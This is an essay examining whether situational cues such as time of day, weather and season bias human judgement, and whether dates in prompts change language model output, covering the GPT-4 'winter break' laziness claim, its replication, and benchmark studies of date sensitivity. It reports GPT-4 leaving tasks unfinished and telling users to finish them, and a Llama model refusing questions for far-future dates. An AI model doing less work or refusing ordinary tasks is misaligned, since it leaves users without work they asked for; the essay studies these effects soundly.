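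The four differences correspond to a Cohen's d of roughly 0.5, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.7. These effects are surprisingly large, given that the big replications of ego depletion found effects of 0.04 to 0.10 from tasks designed to drain self-control. The samples were also too small for such a consistent result to be likely. If the true effect were 0.5 every time, each experiment would have had a 40% to 70% chance of reaching statistical significance, and all four would have done so only about 6% of the time. Kouchaki and Smith may have been lucky. Leaving out unsuccessful experiments or analyses would also produce such a result, though nothing in their paper shows that this happened.

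The average could also hide opposite patterns in different people. May, Hasher and Healey (2023) distinguish morning types, or larks, who rise early and feel best in the morning, from evening types, or owls, who peak later. These preferences are called *chronotypes*. Brian Gunia, Christopher Barnes and Sunita Sah argued that people's honesty depends on how well the time of day suits their chronotype. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Virtuous Rhythms*, they first gave volunteers a paid problem-solving task in the morning and secretly measured cheating. About one in five larks inflated their scores, compared with well over half of the owls. They then gave a similar task to some people in the morning and others in the evening. Larks cheated more in the evening, as Kouchaki and Smith would predict, but owls tended to cheat more in the morning.

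The BBC's *Early risers 'less moral at night'* reports that this research covered almost 200 people in all. The second experiment divided its share of them by both chronotype and time of day, so it compared small groups. If the finding is right, though, the hour has no general effect on honesty. Any study's result would depend on how many larks and owls signed up, and a mention of 1 a.m. would not make a model that imitates people faithfully more or less honest unless the text also indicated which type of person was writing.

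*An Examination of Circadian Impacts on Judgments* reports three studies that used more extreme hours. People judged guilt in hypothetical legal cases either between 3 and 5 a.m. or between 2 and 4 p.m. The researchers expected the night group to give higher guilt ratings and to respond less to the strength of the evidence. The hour changed how alert people said they felt, but it did not change their ratings or their sensitivity to the evidence.

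These participants were assessing somebody else's case, as a loan officer does, whereas Kouchaki and Smith's participants were deciding whether to cheat for money, so both results could be true. The legal studies more closely resemble the loan file, and they give little reason to expect a human reviewer to decide differently at 1 a.m.

Cho and colleagues reported that US federal judges punish more harshly on "sleepy Mondays", when people have lost sleep because the clocks have just gone forward in spring. This finding has also been disputed. In *Are Sleepy Punishers Really Harsh Punishers?*, the legal scholar Holger Spamann (2017) points out that it covered only one of at least two dimensions of harshness, and that the other gave the opposite result. Even the reported effect was statistically significant only because of how the team had transformed a variable and which cases it had excluded.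 When Spamann reanalysed the years 1992 to 2003 with better methods, he found no significant effect. Researchers who can choose among several outcomes, transformations and samples have many chances to find something significant, even if they sincerely believe the result they publish.

### Sunny days and satisfied lives

The classic study of weather and incidental mood is Schwarz and Clore's *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being* (1983). In the first experiment, 61 undergraduates described a recent happy or sad event in vivid detail to put them in a matching mood. In the second, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People interviewed on sunny days said they were happier and more satisfied with their lives, but this difference disappeared if the interviewer first drew their attention to the weather.

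The effect's disappearance suggests that people asked about their whole lives rely partly on how they feel at that moment, and that they discount the feeling once they notice that the rain explains it. But dividing the 84 people by weather and type of interview leaves at most 21 per group on average. A comparison of two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if its d is about 0.9 or more.

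It is also debatable whether these people made a mistake. Describing a sad event reminds someone of something that really happened in their life, and a question about life satisfaction has no correct answer to compare theirs with. By contrast, a loan officer who approves fewer applicants because it is raining is clearly making a mistake.

Larger studies have found that weather has only a small effect on mood, on average. Denissen and colleagues (2008) matched the online diaries of 1,233 people to weather-station records. Temperature, wind and sunlight all had some effect on negative mood, and sunlight also affected tiredness. People differed in how strongly they responded, especially to the length of the day, and standard personality traits did not explain these differences.

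The link between sunshine and life satisfaction has held up somewhat better than the small size of the original experiment would suggest. Dolan (2025), in *Can sunshine make you happier?*, describes a study of a very large Chinese dataset in which people reported slightly higher life satisfaction on sunnier days and slightly fewer depressive symptoms after a sunnier week. The review *How weather conditions affect well-being* cites a German survey by Kämpfer and Mutz that also found higher satisfaction on sunny days.

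So Schwarz and Clore may well be right about the direction of the effect, but if weather affects judgement through mood, a small effect on mood can only produce a smaller effect on judgement. Suppose a sunny day raised people's mood by 0.1 standard deviations, and each standard deviation of mood raised their ratings of their lives by 0.3 standard deviations. Sunshine would then raise the ratings by 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 standard deviations. Mood would probably affect decisions about other people, based on a file of evidence, even less than it affects people's ratings of their own lives.

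### Judges on hot days

In *Temperature and decisions*, Heyes and Saberian (2019) analysed about 207,000 American asylum cases from 2000 to 2004, and their results seemed to show that weather could affect even experienced professionals. For every 10°F (5.6°C) rise in outdoor temperature, immigration judges were 1.1 percentage points less likely to grant asylum, although they worked in climate-controlled buildings. Judges granted asylum in only about 16% of the cases, so this was a relative fall of 6.55%. The effect size (d) was about 0.04, which is detectable only in a very large sample.

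Heyes and Saberian ran checks that seemed to support the finding. The effect nearly disappeared when they used the temperature from the day before or after, and it remained when they changed the statistical model in many ways. But all these checks used the same dataset, which contained mistakes.

In *Comment on "Temperature and Decisions"*, Spamann (2022) reports errors in Heyes and Saberian's data and code. Seven courts were matched with weather data from distant cities. The court in Arlington, Virginia, for example, had the data for Arlington, Texas. Heyes and Saberian had also averaged the weather between 6 a.m. and 4 p.m. Greenwich time instead of local time. And 27% of their cases were applications that the applicants had withdrawn or abandoned, so the outcomes don't reflect a judge's decision. The table shows how the estimate changed as Spamann corrected these errors and then added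 more years.

| Version of the analysis | Cases | Change in asylum grants per extra 10°F (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 2000–2004 | 206,924 | −1.07 | −1.88 to −0.31 |
| Weather from the right place and in local time | 202,963 | −0.67 | −1.45 to 0.20 |
| Better handling of pollution data, which restores the missing 2001 cases | 248,587 | −0.48 | −1.14 to 0.04 |
| Fresh official data, only cases that a judge decided | 138,938 | −0.39 | −1.50 to 0.66 |
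| 1990–2019, matched to the weather on the hearing date | 606,754 | +0.30 | −0.01 to 0.82 |

The corrected data for 2000 to 2004 are too imprecise to rule out the original effect. The data for the longer period do rule it out, and the estimate has the opposite sign. Spamann doesn't conclude that heat makes judges generous, because the confidence interval just includes zero and he had no reason to expect such an effect. For comparison, the gap between a fairly strict judge and a fairly lenient one (the 25th and 75th percentiles) is more than 20 percentage points after adjusting for the characteristics of their cases.

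Using hearing dates also deals with a subtler version of the problem of who turns up when. The original dates recorded when the judge completed a case, which was after the last hearing in 40% of the cases decided on their merits. Spamann suggested that judges who dislike refusing people face to face might postpone the decision, then catch up on the paperwork when it is too hot to go out. Hot days would then have more refusals even if heat did not affect anyone's judgement. This explanation is speculative, but hearing dates avoid the problem because the court sets them long in advance.

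Heyes and Saberian (2022), in *Correction to "Temperature and Decisions" and Reply to Spamann*, accepted several corrections but maintained that their main results were qualitatively unchanged. Their new analysis excluded applicants from China, a quarter of the sample, arguing that many had applied under special rules. The estimate then returned to −0.97. Spamann found that excluding these applicants made no difference over the longer period.

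Roodman (2025), in *Opinion on the Replication Debate over Heyes and Saberian (2019)*, reviewed the dispute as an outsider and sided with Spamann. He argued that judges had considerable discretion over Chinese applicants despite the special rules, because earlier research had found one judge who never granted them asylum and another who granted it to 90% of them. Applying Heyes and Saberian's own revised method to Chinese applicants alone gave a strong effect in the opposite direction. Roodman also checked their secondary finding, that California's parole board is less generous on warm days. The estimated effect was −3.6 percentage points in 2012–2015 but only −0.4 in 2016–2019, with a standard error of 0.8. He concluded that publication bias, or some other selective filtering of results, was the only viable explanation for the asylum finding.

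That settles the asylum claim fairly well, but results from other courts are mixed. Spamann found no temperature effect in 471,897 federal sentencing decisions, and Roodman cites an Australian study that found essentially none. But he also cites a study from Texas, where judges dismissed fewer cases and gave longer sentences on days above 90°F, and one from India, where convictions were more common on hotter days. Temperature may still have a small effect in some courts.

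The analyses above compare warmer and cooler days in the same city and calendar month, so a difference between July and January would not show up. Spamann also compared temperatures across the whole year and again found no effect. This is weak evidence against a summer–winter difference in asylum decisions. It can't show whether people slow down or lose interest in December specifically, because January is just as cold.

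### The rhythm of mood on Twitter

A model could still pick up a human rhythm from text even if that rhythm has little effect on people's decisions. The clearest evidence of such a rhythm comes from *Diurnal and Seasonal Mood Vary with Work, Sleep, and Daylength Across Diverse Cultures* (Golder and Macy, 2011). Golder and Macy collected 509 million Twitter messages posted by 2.4 million people in 84 countries between February 2008 and January 2010. They included up to 400 messages per person and excluded anyone with fewer than 25.

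To measure mood, they counted words from two standard English lists, one for positive affect, such as enthusiasm and delight, and one for negative affect, such as fear and anger. A person can express a lot of both or very little of either, and in these data the correlation between the two was only −0.08.

Golder and Macy then subtracted each person's average from that person's scores. People who post at midnight may be more cheerful or more gloomy than early risers at any hour, so a plain average of midnight posts would mix the effect of the hour with differences between people. After the subtraction, the curves show how the same people's language changes over the day.

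Positive language peaked early in the morning, fell around the start of the working day, rose in the evening and peaked again near midnight. Negative language was lowest in the morning and rose to a peak at night. These daily patterns were almost the same all week, but language was more positive at weekends, and the morning peak came nearly two hours later (9:48 instead of 7:55). In the United Arab Emirates, where the traditional working week ran from Sunday to Thursday, the later morning peak and the more positive language fell on Friday and Saturday, which supports the idea that sleep and work schedules shape the daily pattern. The pattern was broadly similar in North America, Britain and Australia, India, and English-speaking Africa.

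In this study, language late at night was high in both positive and negative words, so the popular summary that people wake up happy and get steadily more miserable is too simple. A model that had learned the rhythm perfectly would write more emotionally at midnight than at midday, but not necessarily more gloomily. Night owls also had markedly different daily patterns, which is the same difficulty that chronotypes raised for the honesty experiments.

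The seasonal pattern was far weaker. The length of the day had no detectable effect on people's use of positive or negative words. People did use slightly more positive words as the days lengthened toward the summer solstice and slightly fewer as they shortened toward winter, with no change in negative words. The correlation was 0.00121, so the changing length of the day accounted for about 1.5 millionths of the variation in people's monthly scores. Golder and Macy could detect such a small correlation because they had 14.3 million scores, and with fewer than about 2.6 million they would probably have missed it.

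### From mood words to judgements

Golder and Macy warn that they measured how people expressed their mood, which social norms can influence, and not how they felt. Counts of emotional words also don't show whether a writer got the facts right, reasoned carefully or put in much effort. Someone who complains about the evening at 11 p.m. may still do arithmetic correctly. A model could learn from this rhythm alone to choose different adjectives at different hours, but nothing in the rhythm would lead it to make more mistakes or turn down more loans.

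Mood in writing could indicate how decisions vary over the day if mood itself changed decisions, but the evidence for that is thin, and the daily patterns of mood and decisions do not match. In their third experiment, Kouchaki and Smith found more lying in the afternoon but no significant difference in positive or negative mood. Counting cheerful words would therefore not have detected whatever made people lie more, if the effect was real. A model can learn that people's work gets worse at some hour only from text that contains both the errors and the hour, as the chess records with clock readings did.

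Ordinary training text seldom gives a reliable time of writing. News stories, emails and forum posts often carry a date and sometimes a time, but novels, manuals and encyclopedia articles rarely show when the author wrote a particular sentence. A time that is shown may also be misleading, because a server's clock can read 1 a.m. when it is 8 a.m. where the writer lives. Heyes and Saberian made this kind of error even with weather records they had prepared for their study, and Golder and Macy had to convert every post to local time before they could draw their curves.

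Soni and colleagues, who object that standard training leaves out the author, propose that developers should train models to estimate

P(next word | previous words, H)

where H stands for the human context, which includes who is writing and in what state. Standard training also treats texts by the same author as if they were unrelated. Golder and Macy could separate the effect of the hour from differences between people only because they knew which posts came from the same person. A model usually can't do this, so it would tend to learn what the people who write at 1 a.m. are like, mixed together with what 1 a.m. does to them.

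A writer's mood is easier to find in text than the time of day, because people often say how they feel. When someone writes "I'm miserable today", a model can connect that mood with the words that follow, even if the text is undated. But the model mostly learns how miserable people write, and few such passages include a decision that could be judged right or wrong.

| Cue | Evidence that it changes judgement | Evidence of a trace in text |
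|---|---|---|
| Time of day | Weak. Small experiments found more cheating later in the day, possibly reversed in owls. Guilt judgements did not change at 3–5 a.m. | Strong for emotional words, but these say nothing about errors or effort |
| Season | Very weak and indirect. Asylum decisions did not vary with temperature across the year. | Detectable but minute, and only in positive words |
| Weather and temperature | Weak to moderate for a small rise in life satisfaction on sunny days. The asylum finding failed reanalysis, and other courts gave mixed results. | Little direct evidence. Golder and Macy measured the length of the day, not the weather. |
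| Incidental mood | Limited. The classic experiments were small and concerned ratings of one's own life. | Strong, because people often name their feelings, but a link to worse decisions is much harder to find |

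## The date in the prompt: from GPT-4's "winter break" to year-long tests

The best-known claim of a situational bias in a language model is about a December slump, although there is hardly any evidence that people judge worse in December. In late 2023, users complained that GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, had become lazy. Some suggested that it had learned from human writing to slow down before the holidays, which soon became known as the *winter break hypothesis*. Within days, someone tested this by changing the date in the system prompt. Nearly three years later, two research teams ran much larger tests, one of which covered every date in a year.

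### How GPT-4 got a reputation for laziness

On the day after Thanksgiving, a user complained that ChatGPT had left part of a job undone, with an instruction to the user to fill in the remaining data (Science Times, 2023). Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, wrote that month that GPT-4 could still carry out tasks but prompted users to do the work, according to CIO Dive. On 8 December, OpenAI (2023) acknowledged the complaints on X, writing that it had not updated the model since 11 November and that the change was not intentional.

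That statement made the hypothesis attractive, because if nobody had changed the model, something in its input might have changed, and the date changes every day. Someone replying to OpenAI's post asked whether a model that imitates people might be less useful in winter, since about 90% of people live in the northern hemisphere. Another user, Mike Swoopskee, suggested that the model had learned from its training text that people slow down in December and put off bigger projects until the new year.

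The timing does not fit the winter-break explanation very well, because people were already complaining in November, about two weeks after the last update. A new version of the model is a more ordinary explanation. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) had compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%. The June version also made more formatting mistakes in code. In a post that CIO Dive quotes, OpenAI said that two training runs on the same data can produce models that differ noticeably in writing style and in what they refuse to do.

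In January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) introduced a new version of GPT-4 Turbo that was meant to leave fewer tasks unfinished. The announcement did not explain why the model had been leaving tasks unfinished, and it did not mention the date in the prompt.

### Lynch's experiment and Arawjo's replication

Rob Lynch, head of product at the legal data company UniCourt, posted the first real test on 11 December 2023, and the programmer Simon Willison (2023) copied the post to his blog. Lynch repeatedly gave GPT-4 Turbo the same request to write a machine learning program without using libraries. The system prompt gave the month as either May or December, and he collected 477 completions with each. They averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, a difference of 5%. A t-test, which compares two averages, gave a p value below 2.28 × 10⁻⁷. If the month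 had no effect on average length, a difference this large would occur by chance less than once in four million experiments.

Lynch did not report an effect size, but it follows from the p value and the sample size. With two samples of 477, that p value corresponds to a t of about 5.2, so

d = t × √(2 ÷ n) = 5.2 × √(2 ÷ 477) ≈ 0.34

This is a small-to-medium effect. It implies that completions with the same date varied with a standard deviation of about 625 characters, so a randomly chosen May completion would be longer than a randomly chosen December one only about 59% of the time. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* reports that Ian Arawjo, then a postdoctoral fellow at Harvard, objected that users would not notice such a small difference, and he was surely right. A program that is 5% shorter is also very different from a reply telling the user to finish the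 job.

Arawjo also tried to reproduce the result with 240 completions and could not. He found that the lengths were not normally distributed (they did not follow a bell curve), so he concluded that Lynch should not have used a t-test. Van der Watt (2023), in *Is ChatGPT becoming lazy and on a winter break?*, reports that Arawjo then ran a test suited to such data and again found no difference.

The point about normality matters little. A t-test needs the averages to be roughly normal, not the individual lengths. The average of 477 completions will be very close to normal unless a few of them are enormously long, which is unlikely given a standard deviation of 625 characters around an average of about 4,200. Skewed data might turn a p value of 0.04 into 0.06, but they would not produce 2.28 × 10⁻⁷ if there were no real difference.

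The failed replication is much more damaging, because Arawjo would probably have detected an effect of the size Lynch reported (d = 0.34) if it existed. His post does not specify whether he collected 240 completions for each month or 240 in total, but his chance of detecting the effect was 96% in the first case and 74% in the second.

Something other than the date may have differed between Lynch's two batches, which could reconcile the results. His post does not mention alternating between the prompts, and *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance* (2026) reports that a model's performance may vary with the hour of the query. Matei Zaharia, who had helped compare the GPT-4 versions, told CIO Dive that text written in December might be less detailed than text written in May, but that the small difference could well be due to chance. The p value makes it very unlikely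 that the difference came from chance in sampling the completions, but chance could still have entered through the choice of the two prompts.

### Why two dates cannot reveal a season

Suppose that Lynch's difference were perfectly repeatable. It would still not show that the month matters, because he wrote only one prompt for each month. We can split the average length of the completions into three parts:

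average length = overall average + effect of the month + effect of that particular prompt

With one prompt per month, the last two parts always arrive together. Hundreds of completions measure their sum very precisely but cannot separate them.

As an invented example, suppose the month has no effect, but the average length varies from date to date with a standard deviation of 150 characters, or 3.6%. The difference between two dates then has a standard deviation of 150 × √2 = 212 characters, the same as the gap Lynch found. About a third of all pairs of dates would differ by at least that much, including pairs from the same month. Lynch's p value doesn't account for this variation, because it reflects only how much completions vary under the same prompt.

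He could have improved the test by using more dates, but not by collecting more completions. Under the same assumption, nine dates from each month, with enough completions for each, would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 212 characters between May and December.

### Every date of 2024

In *Dating the Model*, Sanz-Guerrero, Bui and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of experiment on a large scale, but measured accuracy rather than length. They were worried about benchmarks because many providers insert the current date above the user's system prompt, so a researcher who repeats a test a week later unknowingly sends a different prompt. When the team called Qwen3 through the provider OpenRouter with an empty system prompt and no internet access, the model still reported the correct date.

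They tested nine open models, with 4 to 120 billion parameters, on six datasets. The system prompt stated the current date, and they tried every date from 1 January to 31 December 2024 while holding everything else fixed. Repeated runs with the same date gave identical output, so any difference in output came from the date. The table shows the gap between each model's best and worst date, in percentage points.

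| Task | Average gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions (three datasets) | 2.5 | 6.1 |
| GSM8K, school mathematics problems | 7.8 | 14.4 |
| HumanEval, short Python programs | 4.8 | 7.3 |

Translation quality, measured on the sixth dataset, varied too. Moving the date by one day could also change the ranking of the models. On the exam questions of MMLU, one of the multiple-choice datasets, Qwen3-Next ranked first with the date set to 26 June, and GPT-OSS 120B ranked first with 27 June.

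The date mostly changed answers the model was unsure about. On MMLU, Llama 3.1 8B gave an average probability of 84% to answers that stayed the same all year, but only 42% to answers that depended on the date. Longer answers are more sensitive to the date because a different word near the start changes everything that follows. When this model reasoned step by step before choosing an option, its accuracy varied more between dates.

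Each gap in the table compares the best date of the year with the worst, so it overstates how much results usually differ between dates. This gap grows with the number of dates tested, even if the model stays the same. For results that follow a bell curve, the best and worst of seven dates are about 2.7 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of 366 are almost 6 apart. Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 2.1 points on MMLU, but the standard deviation over the year was about half a point, so two dates picked at random would typically differ by around 0.6 of a point.

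The test sets may also have been small. Nearly all the reported gaps for GSM8K are multiples of 1/132, which suggests the team used about a tenth of the benchmark's 1,319 problems. On a set of that size, the 14% gap would be about 19 problems.

### Looking for a December dip

A winter break would have to appear as a pattern across dates. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues looked for three patterns in the multiple-choice results:

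- **A trend over the year.** For each of the 27 combinations of model and dataset, they calculated the correlation between the date and accuracy. The median was 0.02.
- **Dates that help or harm one model on different datasets.** When they compared two datasets for the same model, a date moved both accuracies to the same side of their yearly averages 51% of the time. Coin tosses would agree 50% of the time.
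- **Dates that help or harm different models.** When they compared two models on the same dataset, the figure was again 51%.

Individual correlations with the date varied around the median, from −0.40 to 0.53. If the dates are independent, a correlation of 0.53 over 366 of them is far too large to be chance, so at least one model's accuracy did drift over the year on one of the datasets. But the drifts had no common direction, as one would expect if each model has its own quirks about dates and none has learned people's seasonal pattern.

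The trend test is also poorly suited to finding a winter break, because it is designed to detect a steady rise or fall. If accuracy dropped by half a standard deviation in December and was otherwise flat, its correlation with the date would be only about −0.07. If it dropped in both December and January, the correlation would be almost zero, because accuracy would be low at both ends of the year.

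Comparing models avoids this problem. If they had all learned the same slump from human text, they would fall below their averages on the same dates, whatever the slump's shape. The comparison would detect a large shared dip in December but could miss a small one, because December is only a twelfth of the year. A dip of one standard deviation in every model would raise the agreement between models from 50% to about 52%, barely distinguishable from the reported 51%. One standard deviation is a small effect here (half a point of accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU), so the data are consistent with a slight December dip but not a dramatic one. Comparing December directly with the other eleven months would be more sensitive.

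The only proprietary model in the study was GPT-5.1, which the team tested from 3 to 9 December 2025. Its accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, varied by up to 4%. The open models varied about as much on GPQA over the whole year, so GPT-5.1 was about as sensitive to the date. But OpenAI inserted the date, so the researchers had to run each test on the actual day and couldn't separate the date's effect from any other daily change on OpenAI's servers. The tests also covered only one week in December, so they can't show whether the model performs differently in other months.

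### Answers that flip while the score stays put

Changing the date in a prompt affects individual answers more than the overall score. Zahran, Fouda and Khasawneh (2026), in *The Date You Didn't Set*, tested six open models on 96 questions from each of four benchmarks. They compared all 36 pairs of nine dates between 2024 and 2026. When the date changed, a median of 6.6% of the questions flipped between correct and incorrect, but the score changed by a median of only 2.3 percentage points.

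In one example, Llama 3.2 3B had to find the zeros of x² + 1 in arithmetic modulo 2, where 2 counts as 0. When the prompt gave the date as 10 February 2025, the model worked out that 1² + 1 = 2, but failed to convert the 2 into 0 and answered that there were no zeros. When the date was 12 February, it made the conversion and answered correctly.

These flips have little overall direction. About six of 96 questions flip between a typical pair of dates. If each flip were equally likely to go either way, the surplus in one direction would average 1.9 questions, or 2.0 percentage points, which is close to the observed change of 2.3 points. A human-like slump would turn many more right answers into wrong ones than the reverse.

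This matters even when the average is stable. If the bank from the loan example used such a model, its approval rate might hardly change from Monday to Tuesday, but some applicants would get a different decision because of the day a clerk submitted their file.

### Changes in length

Zahran and colleagues also measured how much answer length depended on the date. They report a "drift" of 5% for Mistral, 11% to 12% for the two Llama models and Granite, 17% for gpt-oss and 27% for SmolLM3. These figures measure something different from Lynch's 5%, so they don't confirm it.

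The researchers calculated drift by comparing a model's answers to the same question with two different dates in the prompt. They divided the difference in word count, regardless of which answer was longer, by the average of the two lengths, then averaged the results over questions and pairs of dates. Suppose a new date lengthens one answer from 100 to 120 words and shortens another from 120 to 100. Each answer has changed by 20 ÷ 110 = 18%, so the drift is 18%. Lynch would have found no change because he compared average lengths, which are 110 words on both dates.

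If the lengths of his own completions followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 625 characters, two completions with the *same* date would have differed by about 700 characters on average. That is a drift of 17%, because the model picked its words partly at random. Zahran and colleagues removed this randomness by always taking the most probable next token, so their drift does come from the date. It shows that dates change the length of individual answers, but not whether answers get shorter in December, and neither team reports average length by month.

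### A winter effect in Llama?

One result looks seasonal at first. For the Llama models, Zahran and colleagues took 14 July 2026 as the baseline and measured how much each of the 1,096 dates from 2024 to 2026 changed a model's next-word predictions from those it made with the baseline date. For Llama 3.2 3B, January dates changed the predictions 5 times as much as the median date did, and December dates 2.1 times as much. July dates changed them least. Of the 48 dates the team singled out as most disruptive for the two Llama models, 40 fell in mid-December or mid-January.

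The other models did not share this pattern. For Mistral, and to a lesser degree gpt-oss, the year mattered most, and the most disruptive dates were all in 2024. For SmolLM3, no part of the date stood out. If the models had learned a winter slump from the human text they all draw on, it would be odd for only the Llama family to show it.

Two other explanations for the Llama pattern don't involve how people behave in winter. January might differ most because it is the month furthest from the July baseline. The Llama prompt also contains a fixed line, just above the date, that gives December 2023 as the model's knowledge cutoff, and dates in December and January may interact with that line. Zahran and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell these explanations apart without a second baseline. April would be a good choice, because October should then differ most if distance from the baseline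 matters, while January should still stand out if the month itself matters.

A larger shift in the output does not necessarily mean a worse answer either. The disruptive winter dates barely affected the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, though they may have lowered that of the smaller Llama 3.2 3B on two of the four benchmarks. The 3B model's largest drop, 6.2 points, was on MMLU with the date 15 December 2024, when eight answers went from right to wrong and two from wrong to right. A split at least that uneven happens by chance about 11% of the time, and the team had made 144 such comparisons. This is the closest either study comes to a winter effect on accuracy.

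A date in the prompt can lower a model's accuracy for reasons unrelated to the season. When the team searched all years from 0 to 9999 for harmful dates, they found that 17 January 3846 lowered the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU by 36.5 points. The model mostly refused to answer, often with a reply that the year was far beyond its knowledge cutoff. Yet 14 July of the same year did not lower its accuracy. For Llama 3.2 3B, dates in 1941 and 1963 lowered accuracy by up to 21 points, and changing the printed cutoff to 1900 removed most of the loss. The May and December prompts in Lynch's test were also at different distances from the end of GPT-4 Turbo's training data, so a difference between their results could reflect that distance instead of the time of year.

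### Pinning the date

The obvious remedy is to fix, or *pin*, the date at one value for every run. With the date and all other settings fixed, Zahran and colleagues got exactly the same output each time. They recommend pinning the date, saving it with the results and reporting it. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues prefer to remove the date where possible. In their tests, removing it never pushed accuracy outside the range they had seen across the year.

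Few researchers fix the date in the prompt or report it. Zahran and colleagues examined 11 widely used evaluation programs and leaderboards and found that none fixes the date by default. Of 16 published papers that used models whose prompts automatically include the date, 13 named the graphics processor used, but none gave the date in the prompt.

Pinning the date in the prompt makes a test repeatable, but the model's answers can still depend on the date. A bank that tested its loan model on one fixed date would get the same score every time, but wouldn't know how many applicants might get a different answer the next day. To find out, it would need to run the same applications under several dates and count how many decisions changed. The bank could then remove the date from the prompt if the decision doesn't require it. The date is harder to remove from a general assistant's prompt, because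 people ask about deadlines, birthdays and the news.

### An inherited slump or ordinary sensitivity?

The date clearly passes the irrelevance test, one of the four tests for an inherited bias. It has no bearing on a school mathematics problem, and when Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues had a model check their benchmark questions for any that depended on the date, the model found none.

How people's own performance changes with the season is much less clear. Lynch's result matches the popular idea that people work less in December, but nobody has established that they do. UConn Today's *Long Breaks Tied to Dip in Cognitive Test Performance* describes a study of the "summer slide" at school, in which scores on laboratory tests of general mental abilities were consistently lowest in the summer months. A model that had learned this pattern would do worse when its prompt gave a July date. The winter-break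 idea also concerns effort rather than ability, so stable accuracy on short questions is only indirect evidence against it.

Lynch's effect has not held across dates, since he tried one prompt for each month and Arawjo could not replicate his comparison. Effects on accuracy do appear with many different dates, but their direction varies by model.

The date's effects are also no larger than ordinary prompt sensitivity. For Llama 3.1 8B on MMLU, changing the date made accuracy vary by 0.78% of its average, as did using six wordings of the system prompt. Changing the order of the answer options had nearly the same effect (0.75%). In the study by Zahran and colleagues, moving the date forward by one day flipped a median of 4.3% of the questions, while changing only the number of prompts processed at once flipped 4.2%. Politeness seems to have a similar effect. A technical report from Wharton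 concludes that being polite to a model influences individual responses but makes little difference overall.

For accuracy, changing the date seems to matter about as much as any other small change of wording. The original claim, that models do *less work* in December, remains almost untested. An adequate experiment would give a model long tasks under every date of the year and compare its average output length in December with that in the other months. If averages varied between dates by 150 characters, as in the invented example above, comparing the 31 dates in December with the 335 others would be enough to detect a shortening of about 2%, well below the 5% that Lynch found. The experiment would also need a variety of tasks, because shorter output on a single programming request might be peculiar to that request.

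Length alone would not be enough to measure effort, since a shorter program may be a better one. *LIFEBench* (2025) measures effort more directly by separating refusals, in which a model declines a long task and writes almost nothing, from partial attempts, in which it writes an outline or an unfinished text. *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models* (2025) checks whether models stop early or skip content when a task requires a long or multi-part answer. Counting unfinished parts under each date would measure something much closer to what GPT-4's users complained about.

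Two additions to the test would help to explain any slump. The first is to tell the model that the user is in Sydney, where July is in winter. The slump should then appear in July if the model learned it from text about dark evenings, but stay in December if it learned it from text about Christmas. The second is to run the same dates on a base model, which would show whether the slump was present before post-training.

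## Time of day and tiredness in models

Suppose a bank notices that its loan model declines more applicants late at night. The files might carry a 1 a.m. timestamp, so the prompt shows that it is late. The bank might be sending files without timestamps at 1 a.m., when the provider's servers are running differently. Or the files might come at the end of one long conversation that the bank opened that morning. In each case the model's decisions would resemble a tired clerk's, but only the timestamp is a situational cue that could trigger a bias learned from what people write about late hours.

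### Telling a model that it is late

Levinson and Agostino (2025), in *Every 28 Days the AI Dreams of Soft Skin and Burning Stars*, gave language models simulated hormone cycles. They wrote functions that imitate how cortisol, oestrogen and other hormones rise and fall, some over a day and some over a 28-day menstrual cycle. They then used language models to turn the simulated levels into system prompts with a matching emotional tone, adding everyday details such as a visit to a hardware store in Argentina.

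Happy words were most common in the morning prompts, while the night prompts had more sad and fearful words. These words appeared in the prompts themselves, not in answers to a task, so they show what the models associate with each hour. "Fatigue" and "tired" were distinctive words for the second half of the menstrual cycle, which Levinson and Agostino call a common cultural stereotype. The daily pattern looks like a stereotype too. The prompts were cheerful in the morning and gloomy at night, but Golder and Macy found that people's Twitter posts near midnight were high in positive words as well as negative ones.

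Levinson and Agostino then tested whether the prompts affected performance. Models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 answered questions from four standard benchmarks, with either a hormone prompt or a neutral one. Scores were highest with morning prompts and lowest with night prompts, but no difference was statistically significant (every p value was above 0.11). Levinson and Agostino argue that the trend is consistent enough to suggest a small real effect. But all four benchmarks used the same models and the same kind of prompts, so they are not independent confirmations, and the pair describe performance as stable in the caption to their chart. Another model also graded the answers for relevance as well as correctness, so a gloomy digression could have lowered the score of a correct answer. The experiment shows that models have learned how people talk about mornings and nights, but not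 that they perform worse with night prompts.

Stating the time in a prompt can lower a model's score without making the model less able. In an informal test posted online, somebody added the time to 20 short questions, such as how often the letter "e" appears in "nevertheless". Accuracy fell by about 10%, but by nearly the same amount whatever the hour, whereas a real night-time slump would have made the scores differ between 2 p.m. and 2 a.m. The model mostly still answered correctly, but it now used full sentences, which the grading program marked wrong because it expected only the number 4. Twenty questions are too few to say much about the size of the effect.

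The closest parallel to telling a model it is tired is telling it that it is drunk. In *LLMs on Drugs*, Doudkin (2025) gave GPT-5-mini 100 school science questions with a sentence saying it was under the influence of one of four drugs, and compared the results with a sober control. The model had to end with a line giving the letter of its answer, and a response without that letter counted as wrong.

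| Stated condition | Correct out of 100 | Answers given | Correct among answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sober | 45 | 79 | 57% |
| Cannabis | 30 | 62 | 48% |
| Cocaine | 21 | 45 | 47% |
| LSD | 19 | 47 | 40% |
| Alcohol | 10 | 40 | 25% |

Missing answers explain most of the fall from 45 to 10. Doudkin capped replies at 300 tokens, and 60 of the "drunk" model's replies ended before reaching an answer. If the other 40 had been right 57% of the time, the model would have scored about 23, so the missing answers account for about 22 of the 35 lost points. Those 40 were right only 25% of the time, which is what guessing among four options would give. The grading program accepted the first option letter it found, so it may sometimes have counted an ordinary "A" as an answer.

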